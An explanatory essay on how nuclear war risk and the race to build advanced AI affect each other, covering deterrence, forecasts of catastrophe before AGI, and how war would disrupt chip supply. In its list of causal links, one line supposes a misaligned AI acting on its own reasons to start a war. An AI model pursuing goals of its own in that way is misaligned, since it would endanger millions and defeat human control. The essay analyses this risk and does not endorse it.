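# Nuclear War Risk and Advanced AI: How Each Affects the Other, and How Scenarios of Mid-Century Treat Them

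## Nuclear deterrence and the race to build advanced AI

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. A few companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that can do most of the mental work people do, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. A nuclear war could delay such AI or change who builds it. The AI, or the race to build it first, could make a nuclear war more or less likely. Few people know both subjects well. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours in an interview that AI experts understand the coming technology but are not experts on deterrence, while nuclear specialists are not entirely on top of the latest AI.

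### How deterrence works

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. If a government expects to lose its own cities in retaliation, hardly any gain would justify attacking. The threat works only if the state making it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, an ability called second-strike capability. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same 80,000 Hours interview, called this capability the cornerstone of deterrence because striking first is suicidal while both sides have it.

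A counterforce strike, meaning an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces to prevent or limit retaliation, has to be nearly perfect, and the attacker has to know beforehand that it will be. The size of an arsenal therefore matters less than one might expect. If a state has 620 warheads, roughly China's number, and an enemy destroys 95 per cent of them, 31 remain. This calculation is crude, since a surviving warhead is useless without a missile to carry it and a crew that receives the order, but even a few warheads could do enormous damage. Zhang (2026), in *China’s Nuclear Buildup*, quotes Mao Zedong telling the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs would be enough to destroy a country like West Germany. Donald Trump put the number at "about ten" in a television interview in November 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*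 (2026).

Deterrence also changes how states bargain short of war. Winter-Levy said that in contests between nuclear powers, the "balance of nerves" counts for more than the balance of power, and the side willing to run the higher risk tends to win. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet Washington loses its leverage on matters that Moscow cares about enough, because Moscow can always raise the risk of nuclear use. A state with far better AI should face the same limit as long as its rivals can still retaliate.

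Nuclear deterrence does not stop all fighting. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), which presents the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Both governments then took steps to avoid escalation, which may have been due to deterrence or to luck.

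### What has to survive

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and waves and shipping drown out the little noise they make. According to Winter-Levy, they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. The United States has 14 that carry nuclear missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on American strategic forces, the 12 that are operational at one time carry about 1,000 warheads, or around 80 each. One submarine that escaped would therefore carry more than twice the 31 warheads in the example above. The United Kingdom relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent.

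Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. They hide these mobile launchers under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move them often. The United States has never adopted them, because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their roads.

Silos are another matter. Anyone with satellite pictures can find a silo, so the missile inside depends on reinforced concrete and on sheer numbers: the attacker must spend at least one accurate warhead on each hole in the ground. The United States keeps 400 missiles across 450 silos. China has built some 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020, as Zhang reports. A state can also save its silo missiles by launching on warning, which means firing them once sensors show an attack on its way and before the enemy's warheads land. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Leaders who plan to launch on warning must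 therefore decide within minutes, on the word of their sensors. (Bombers, the remaining part of the American force, can take off on warning and still turn back.)

A leader must also be able to give the launch order, and the order must reach the weapons. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that warn of an attack and carry a leader's decision to the weapons. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe its basic requirement as "always/never". The system must always carry out a president's launch order, whatever the damage, and must never allow a launch without one. These aims conflict, since each lock added to prevent an unauthorised launch is one more thing that can fail when the order is real.

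By one estimate, the American nuclear command system has 250 parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command describes a rule that warning of an attack should draw on two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar. It also describes aircraft that serve as command posts if those on the ground are destroyed, and others that relay orders to submerged submarines. An enemy who could cut these links could prevent retaliation without finding the missiles.

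### AGI, superintelligence and the race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, for instance, uses "superintelligence" only for AI that surpasses people in every cognitive field.

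People describe AI development as a race because they expect whoever builds advanced AI first to gain a great deal. Some of the expected gains are ordinary, such as faster science, more productive industry and better weapons. The more dramatic gains would come from using AI to help build its successors. If a laboratory's AI does the research that produces a better AI, which then does the research faster still, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. The leader might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. The Modern War Institute essay cites a report that likens sole possession of superintelligence to the position of "the Conquistadors to the Aztecs".

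The United States and China are the two states racing to build advanced AI. American officials had assumed a comfortable lead until the Chinese company DeepSeek produced strong models at low cost. The Trump administration now supports open models, which anyone can download and run, largely so that the world will adopt American AI rather than Chinese AI.

The race to build advanced AI may not have a finishing line. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar whose work the Modern War Institute essay draws on, points out that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb a technology often mattered more than inventing it. A project paper from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a similar point about armies, which gain their advantage by working a new capability into training and doctrine, a slow process. The argument is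 good for past technologies but weaker for AI, which might do some of the absorbing itself. The risk of war may also depend less on whether the race can be won than on what governments believe, since a leader who thinks a rival is about to win for good has a motive to act even if that belief is wrong.

### Where the comparison with the bomb holds

Officials and researchers often compare advanced AI with the atomic bomb, and the comparison is sound in some respects. Both came from scientific breakthroughs that upset older ideas about war, and both endanger the country that builds them along with everyone else. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that armed forces had existed to win wars but from then on must exist to avert them. People who now have to think about mutual vulnerability or escalation between AI powers can draw on the work of nuclear strategists, who have studied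 these problems in more depth than anyone else.

Advanced AI differs from nuclear weapons in how easily other states can detect a breakthrough. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, British and American weather aircraft caught the fallout on paper filters, though some senior people in Washington still refused to believe it. A data centre that reaches superintelligence releases no fallout. According to the Modern War Institute essay, states will probably recognise superintelligence late and gradually, perhaps including the state that built it.

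Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who controls them. Governments built the bomb in secret and kept control of it, whereas private companies lead in AI and some publish their models. Because a bomb has no aims of its own, nuclear security is a matter of controlling people. AI safety must also deal with misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Perhaps the most important difference for the risk of war is how secure a state can be in second place. China has about 620 warheads, against roughly 4,000 each in the American and Russian stockpiles, and for decades it managed with far fewer, because a small force that can survive an attack is enough to deter one. A state in second place in AI may have no comparable security if the leader's advantage keeps growing. Lalwani and Winter-Levy argue that nuclear weapons can provide it. A state that loses the AI race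 but can still retaliate remains very hard to coerce over its territory or its government's survival. If it lost the ability to retaliate, the leader's AI advantage would come much closer to domination.

### The position in late 2026

The arms control of the Cold War and after has largely lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had held each side to 1,550 deployed weapons (Drozdenko, 2026, *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*). Vladimir Putin had offered to keep respecting the central limits while the two sides worked out a successor. Trump turned him down, and there are still no negotiations with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*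 that the treaty's declarations had also been a source of official figures on deployed weapons, which outsiders must now estimate.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but set out no steps towards limits. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi left out China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts before it will talk, an omission that may be significant.

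The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is also in trouble. Under the treaty, most states agree to forgo nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers agree in return to pursue disarmament. On 22 May, its 2026 review conference became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*.

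China's arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620, and the US Defense Department expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Reaching 1,000 by the end of 2030 would require adding about 76 warheads a year, but SIPRI's estimate rose by only about 20 during 2025. In July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think it was a JL-2, an older type that cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China.

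Some in Washington see China's nuclear build-up as a bid for parity or for the means to coerce neighbours. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, finds an older motive. In this account, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and feared that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave it unable to strike back. Chinese officials would describe their aims as defensive in either case, so their statements do little to show which explanation is right. But if Zhang is right, worry about China's ability to retaliate was already driving the build-up before advanced AI became a factor, and the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, will add to that worry.

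Change has been faster in AI. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so it already helps to build its successors. Kristensen and Korda say that AI also contributes to many nuclear command systems, and that analysts assume it is used mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, well away from targeting and launch. Secrecy makes that assumption hard to check.

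### How the two risks connect

Six causal links run between nuclear war and advanced AI.

- War may delay AI by destroying the people, factories and power supplies that its development needs, or may hand the lead to a country that the war spared. How much this matters depends on the chance of a nuclear war before AGI arrives, on which forecasters differ.
- An AI lead may threaten retaliatory forces. Lalwani names three routes: destroying every weapon at once, disabling the command network, or building missile defences that stop whatever survives. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, thinks AI is already making submarines and mobile missiles easier to track.
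- Fear of a rival's lead may prompt an attack. This would be preventive war, which a state begins to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.
- AI may mislead decision-makers with false or overconfident warnings, or hurry them when they most need time.
- Misaligned AI may itself be an actor, with its own reasons to start a war or to avoid one.
- AI may lower nuclear risk. It could improve early warning and help to hide retaliatory forces with better decoys. Shared concern about AI has also, in the view of Perry World House, already produced modest progress on nuclear risk outside the old treaty formats.

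These links can reinforce one another. A government that fears losing its submarines and mobile missiles to a first strike may adopt a policy of launching on warning, then rely on AI to interpret sensor data quickly enough. These measures would guard against a disarming strike but make accidental war more likely, and the government could adopt them years before any rival was able to disarm it.

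## How likely a nuclear catastrophe is before AGI arrives

Based on the median nuclear expert's forecast, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before AGI is about 1.5% if AGI arrives at the end of 2032 and about 6% if it arrives at the end of 2050. A nuclear catastrophe here means nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people. Superforecasters, who have been measured as unusually accurate on geopolitical questions, put the risk at about one-fifth of those levels. These figures all combine a forecast of war with a forecast of AI, and neither forecast is reliable.

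### The largest survey of nuclear experts

The best evidence on the risk of nuclear war is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. In it, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period by 2045. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

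The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A separate sample of 401 members of the US public gave a median of 10%. Answers varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%, so about a quarter of them answered no higher than the median superforecaster. The middle half of the superforecasters ranged from 0.15% to 2.3%. The experts' median and quartiles imply a mean of at least 6%, which is arguably the better estimate for someone who doesn't know which expert to trust.

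Participants with high forecasts pointed to the war in Ukraine, the spread of nuclear weapons and the collapse of arms control. Those with low forecasts replied that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that leaders want to survive. They also thought killing 10 million people would take a large attack on major cities, which a government might avoid even after starting a nuclear war.

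It is hard to say which group to believe. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months, and nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear war. As an indirect check, the survey asked participants to guess the median expert's forecast. The third of experts who guessed worst had a median forecast of their own of 25%, compared with 2% for the third who guessed best, so some of the highest forecasts may come from people who misjudge their colleagues' views. But the check is inconclusive, because experts who were good at guessing their colleagues' views on nearer events, such as whether Iran would get the bomb, tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe. The sample is also lopsided, since the survey was in English and very few participants came from East Asia or Eastern Europe.

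The Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), an announcement of a seminar on an article based on the survey, gives the same medians. It repeats the 2024 forecasts, so it does not show what experts thought a year later.

### What would raise or lower the risk

Participants also said how their forecast would change if they knew a given event would happen by 2030. In the table below, "conflict" means more than 500 deaths in a calendar year, and all figures are medians.

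| Event by 2030 | Chance (experts) | Risk multiplied by (experts) | Chance (superforecasters) | Risk multiplied by (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Conflict between Russia and the United States | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Conflict between Russia and another NATO member | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
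| Conflict between China and the United States | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |

These multipliers are not causal estimates, because someone who learns that Russia and NATO will fight also learns that their relations have got much worse, and raises the forecast for both reasons.

The table does give a rough idea of where the risk lies. Multiplying the chance of an event by its multiplier gives the share of all catastrophe risk found in futures where the event happens. For an invasion of Taiwan the experts' figures give 25% × 2.3, or 57%. More than half of the risk that experts see up to 2045 is thus in futures where China invades Taiwan by 2030, although the catastrophe in such a future need not start there. The same sum for Russia and a NATO member other than the United States gives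 30%. (Both sums mix medians from different groups of respondents, so they are only approximate.)

Many events left the median forecast unchanged, including summits between adversaries, a North Korean nuclear test, an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and submarines becoming easier to detect. The submarine result is surprising because submarines are the forces most likely to survive a first strike. One explanation is that the question only covered the period up to 2030, and submarines could become somewhat easier to detect long before an enemy could find all of them at once.

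The survey asked participants to estimate how much each of six policies would cut the risk, counting only the policy's causal effect, and how likely governments were to adopt it if they decided within about three years.

| Policy | Cut in risk (experts) | Cut in risk (superforecasters) | Chance of adoption (experts) | Chance of adoption (superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
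| Fail-safe reviews, in which each state looks for ways its own systems could cause an unintended launch | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| US president loses sole authority to order a launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
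| Treaty to stop producing material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | not asked | not asked |

These cuts are relative, so a crisis network would lower the experts' median estimate of the risk from 5% to 3.75%. Their median estimate of the chance that governments would not build one was 85%. Assuming a $500 million campaign for fail-safe reviews, the experts' median estimate of the chance of adoption rose from 15% to 30%, but the superforecasters' rose only from 7% to 10%. Ending the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons was the only policy on the list that some respondents thought dangerous in itself. Eight percent of experts and 11% of superforecasters expected it to raise the risk, because it could slow an American response and make the threat of retaliation less credible. Williams and colleagues concede that their list leaned towards disarmament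 and restraint. A list with more proposals for strengthening arsenals might have appealed to other experts.

The experts' answer on AI is the most relevant to AGI. The median expert in 2024 estimated that a limited moratorium on AI in nuclear command would remove a fifth of the risk, which implies that they thought such AI already accounted for at least that much of it.

### From a forecast to an annual hazard

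Forecasts with different deadlines can only be compared once they are in the same unit. The annual hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard $h$ is constant, the chance of getting through $n$ years without the event is $e^{-hn}$. A forecast of probability $P$ over $n$ years therefore implies

$$h = \frac{-\ln(1-P)}{n}$$

A 5% chance over about 20 years works out to 0.26% a year, and a 1% chance to 0.05%. Because these probabilities are small, dividing by the number of years gives almost the same answer (0.25% a year for the 5% estimate). The public's 10% comes to about 0.5% a year, and the upper-quartile expert's 18.5% to about 1%.

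Williams and colleagues list earlier surveys that allow a comparison. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median of 29% for the use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, which is 0.68% a year. In 2005 Richard Lugar, an American senator, polled 79 specialists, whose median was 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. Fifty national security experts in 2015 gave a median of 5% for a nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years, or about 0.2% a year. (Elsewhere Williams and colleagues give that result as 6.8% by 2030, which would be about twice the hazard.)

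The highest of these hazards are for the use of even one weapon, which is more likely than 10 million deaths. That difference does not explain the result of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Superforecasters there gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. Any such event would also be a nuclear catastrophe by the 2024 definition, which requires only an eightieth as many deaths. Yet two years after the tournament, superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe only a 1% chance by 2045. The extra five years cannot explain this. The two groups were not the same people, and the tournament took place in the months after Russia invaded Ukraine. A factor of two between surveys is probably noise.

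History does not narrow the range much either. The bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer than 10 million people, so there have been no nuclear catastrophes in 81 years. Some forecasters in the tournament applied the "rule of three", a statistical rule of thumb by which an event that has not happened in $n$ years probably has an annual hazard below $3/n$. Here that is 3.7%, about 15 times the median expert's figure. The chance of getting through 81 years without a catastrophe would have been 44% at a hazard of 1% a year and 96% at 0.05%, so the record since 1945 slightly favours the lower number but rules out neither. Other forecasters tried to learn more from near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but they had to guess how close each had come to catastrophe.

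The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) shows how widely experts disagree. In three workshops, 36 experts started from imagined crises in which 25 people had died, and estimated the chance of each further step up to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, their estimates of all-out nuclear war differed by 20 orders of magnitude. Much of that gap comes from multiplying the chances of successive steps. Over five steps, a 10% chance for each gives 1 in 100,000, while a 1% chance for each gives 1 in 10 billion. The 2024 survey asked for a single overall number, which may have made the experts seem to agree more than their reasoning implied.

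### Why some expert polls sound much worse

Polls by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, seem grimmer. In *Global Foresight 2025* (2025), 40% of 357 strategists and foresight specialists polled in late 2024 expected a world war within ten years, and 48% expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon. In *Global Foresight 2036*, which polled 447 people in late 2025, just over 40% again expected a world war, but only 22% expected nuclear use.

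These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent thought a world war had a 40% chance, none should answer that they expect one, and the share would be 0%. It would be 100% if they all thought the chance was 60%. Converting the share into a probability requires knowing how confident respondents were.

A small change of opinion among people who are nearly undecided can therefore move the share a long way, which may be part of why the share expecting nuclear use halved in a year. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist who commented on the results, suggested that people had become less worried about Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. The share expecting Russian use did fall, from 26% to 15%. The poll also counts any nuclear use, while the 2024 survey asked about 10 million deaths. But the median expert in that survey gave only a 1% chance of even a single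 deliberate detonation by 2030.

The polls are more useful for showing what strategists fear. In late 2025, 70% of respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 50% two years earlier.

### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of AGI disagree by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2050 among AI experts, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. These forecasts assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 and a median date in the late 2050s.

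The panel's definition is also demanding. AI on the market must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI that does most cognitive tasks as well as a skilled human would come earlier.

The panel may have underestimated how fast AI will progress. It also forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. The median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, but by late 2026 models were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This does not prove that the panel was wrong about every other occupation.

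Professional AI forecasters have recently moved towards earlier dates for AGI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, pushed their dates back during 2025 and then brought them forward in early 2026. The project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still. In the Atlantic Council's latest poll, 58% of respondents expected AGI by 2036, although this figure too is a share of respondents, not a probability.

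The institute's panel gave figures that imply only about a one-in-ten chance that AGI will arrive by 2032. People who expect AI to keep taking over AI research will find that date easier to believe.

### The chance that war comes first

War and AGI are competing risks, in the statistical sense that whichever happens first changes or removes the chance of the other. The probability that war comes first is

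$$P = \int_0^\infty h(t)\,S(t)\,[1-F(t)]\,dt$$

where $h(t)$ is the hazard of a nuclear catastrophe at time $t$, $S(t)$ is the chance that none has happened by then, and $F(t)$ is the chance that AGI has already arrived. In words: for each future year, take the chance of war in that year, multiply it by the chance of no war so far and by the chance that there is still no AGI, and add up the years.

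If the annual risk of a nuclear catastrophe is constant and independent of AI, the probability of one occurring before AGI is roughly that risk multiplied by the average wait for AGI. This is the mean wait rather than the median, so a small chance of a very long wait raises the result. The table measures the wait from the end of 2026. Its last column uses the expert panel's dates and assumes that AGI arrives before 2100 and that the probability is spread evenly between the published quartiles.

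| Annual hazard | AGI at end of 2032 | AGI at end of 2050 | AGI on the panel's spread of dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (median superforecaster) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.25% (median expert) | 1.5% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| 1% (upper-quartile expert) | 5.8% | 21% | 23% |

Based on the median expert's forecast, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe before AGI is 6.7% if AGI is assumed to arrive this century and nearly 9% without that assumption, counting only wars before 2100. Disagreement about the risk of war affects the estimate more than disagreement about when AGI will arrive. Moving AGI from 2032 to 2050 multiplies the estimate by about four, while switching from the median superforecaster to the upper-quartile expert multiplies it by about 20.

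### Whether the hazard is constant and independent of AI

Forecasters seem to treat the annual risk of nuclear catastrophe as roughly constant over the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the nuclear experts' forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 all worked out to between 0.11% and 0.12% a year. The assumption is much weaker over a few years, because nuclear risk is probably concentrated in a few very dangerous weeks separated by long quiet periods.

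Bursts of risk may average out over 24 years, but the risk over six years depends heavily on whether a crisis over Taiwan happens in that time. If the median expert's risk is 5% overall and 11.5% with an invasion, it must be just under 3% without one. If all the extra risk from an invasion fell before the end of 2032, the chance of a catastrophe before AGI in 2032 would be about 3%, twice the figure in the table. That estimate is somewhat high, because part of the extra risk comes from bad relations that would last beyond 2032. An invasion could also delay AGI by cutting off the supply of chips, which would lengthen the period before AGI just as the risk rose.

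The assumption that this risk is independent of AI is harder to defend. The experts who said 5% were forecasting the real world up to 2045, and some of them presumably expected AGI well before then. Their 0.25% a year is therefore an average over years before and after AGI, and nobody asked them to separate the two. Some forecasters make the distinction unprompted. In an exercise on large calamities by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), one participant attached the condition "If no ASI" (no superintelligence) to an estimate.

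The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. It asked for forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and a 10% chance of one related to AI. With slow progress, the AI figure was 2%, and experts attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 7%. Subtracting the AI part leaves roughly 5% in both cases, so the experts seem to think that the danger from everything else is about the same however fast AI advances. This gives only limited support to the idea that nuclear risk is independent of AI progress, because the survey did not ask about nuclear war separately, and a nuclear war started by an AI error would presumably count as related to AI.

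Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.25% until two years before AGI, then rises fivefold because a rival panics or militaries rush AI into their command systems. The chance that war comes before AGI would be 3.4% for AGI in 2032, compared with 1.5% if the risk stayed constant. For AGI in 2050, it would be 7.7% instead of 5.8%. AI could also make those two years safer, but even cutting their risk to zero would lower the total by only half a percentage point. The long-run average is therefore a poor guide for anyone who expects AGI soon, because most of the risk could come in the last two years.

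## How a nuclear war would delay or change AI development

A nuclear war would delay AI mainly by cutting off the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan. The location of a war could therefore matter more for AI than the number of weapons used. A conventional war over Taiwan could delay AGI by years, while a small nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill 27 million people without damaging any leading AI laboratory or chip plant. A large exchange between the United States and Russia would destroy much of the AI industry and might cause a famine that left few people free to rebuild it.

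### Chips and the machines that make them

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips have no factories of their own. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) notes that losing TSMC's output for even days or weeks would affect the supply and price of many goods around the world.

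Taiwan's chip plants could stop working without being bombed. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave TSMC's plants inoperable because they need constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts and software. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, add that Taiwanese staff could sabotage the plants or refuse to work, foreign suppliers could disable the machines remotely, or the plants could run out of neon gas. They expect that the supply of chips to AI companies would fall drastically for years even if China took the island quickly and without bloodshed.

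Replacing the plants would be slow. TSMC announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States, and its first Arizona plant was still increasing production in July 2026, after five years of construction (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). Handel Jones of the research firm International Business Strategies estimates that this plant makes about 30,000 silicon wafers a month, compared with 250,000 to 300,000 made with TSMC's advanced processes in Taiwan (SETN, 2026, *紐時：輝達、蘋果仍仰賴台製晶片 台積電亞利桑那廠難改變現況*, relaying a New York Times report). Jones puts Arizona at 10% to 12% of TSMC's global supply, using a process about two generations behind the best in Taiwan.

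The Arizona chips also have to go to Taiwan for packaging, which connects a finished chip to its memory and the rest of the machine. Until TSMC or its partners can package chips in the United States, a blockade of Taiwan would delay the chips made in Arizona too.

TSMC now plans 12 American facilities at a cost of $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). But it is also building or planning 16 in Taiwan, according to Taiwan's economy minister in TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026). Taiwan has nearly all the advanced chipmaking capacity and is adding more, so its share should fall only slowly. Taiwanese rules also keep TSMC's overseas plants at least one generation behind those at home. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects most advanced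 chips to come from Taiwan for the foreseeable future.

New chip plants anywhere depend on the Dutch company ASML. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductor nationalism and the global chip supply chain* notes that ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. ASML depends on specialists such as the German firm Zeiss, which makes its mirrors. A war between Russia and NATO could therefore stop new chip plants from opening in Asia and America, even if neither was attacked. Plants already running would continue until they needed parts.

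If Taiwan were lost, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and researchers could go on finding ways to get more out of them. This is probably the most important limit on the argument from chips. The length of the delay would depend on how much computing power companies had installed when the war began. It would be long if AI still needed ten times more to reach AGI, but there might be hardly any delay if they had already installed enough.

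### Power, money and people

Data centres are easier to replace than chip plants, but they need a lot of electricity. Bombs could destroy the buildings, the power stations that supply them or the fuel those stations burn.

Nuclear weapons can also damage a grid from a distance. When one explodes above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons out of the air below, and those electrons produce an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) that reaches everything within sight of the explosion. The first part of the pulse lasts about a millionth of a second and can burn out electronics. A slower part drives currents through long power lines and can overheat the large transformers that grids need, which often take more than a year to replace. In 1962 an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

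Nobody knows how much of a modern power grid would fail after an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a nuclear explosion. A country could conceivably lose most of its AI capacity this way without losing a city, and the war might not count as a nuclear catastrophe. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, an essay that argues for much lower estimates of the danger, mentions EMP damage to power grids and devices among the knock-on effects it does not estimate separately.

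War would also cut off funding for AI. AI companies spend heavily in the hope of later profit, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that even the threat of war could make investors hold back. If customers stopped buying phones and computers, chipmakers would have less reason to build plants. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, warns that a local nuclear shock could spread through global supply chains, financial systems and communication networks.

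The effect of losing researchers is harder to judge. In 2023 the leading Western laboratories had most of their staff in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that losing thousands of experts there to death, conscription or evacuation would plausibly delay AI development by years. That seems less certain now that AI does much of the research and China has strong laboratories. But a laboratory that has replaced people with AI depends more on its data centres, so losing them would do it more harm.

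### From a regional war to a nuclear winter

The blasts from a nuclear war confined to South Asia would not damage the AI supply chain, and the war would affect AI mainly through the weather. Burning cities produce soot, and a hot enough fire can carry it into the stratosphere. Sunlight warms the soot there and lifts it further, out of reach of rain, so it can block sunlight for years. Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that would follow if enough soot got that high.

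The most detailed famine estimates date from 2022, when climate and food researchers ran crop and fishery models for six amounts of soot. The table shows the results for three of those amounts. The last column gives the number of people who would have no food at the end of the second year if everyone else received just enough to survive.

| War | Weapons on urban targets | Killed directly | Soot (million tonnes) | Fall in crop calories | People without food |
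|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 5 | 7% | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 47 | up to 50% | 2.5 billion |
| United States, its allies, Russia and China | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 150 | about 90% | 5.3 billion |

The effects of a nuclear war on climate would last about a decade and be worst in the first few years. According to research described in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), the largest war could cool the Earth by about 5°C or more, which is how much colder the planet was during the last ice age than it is now.

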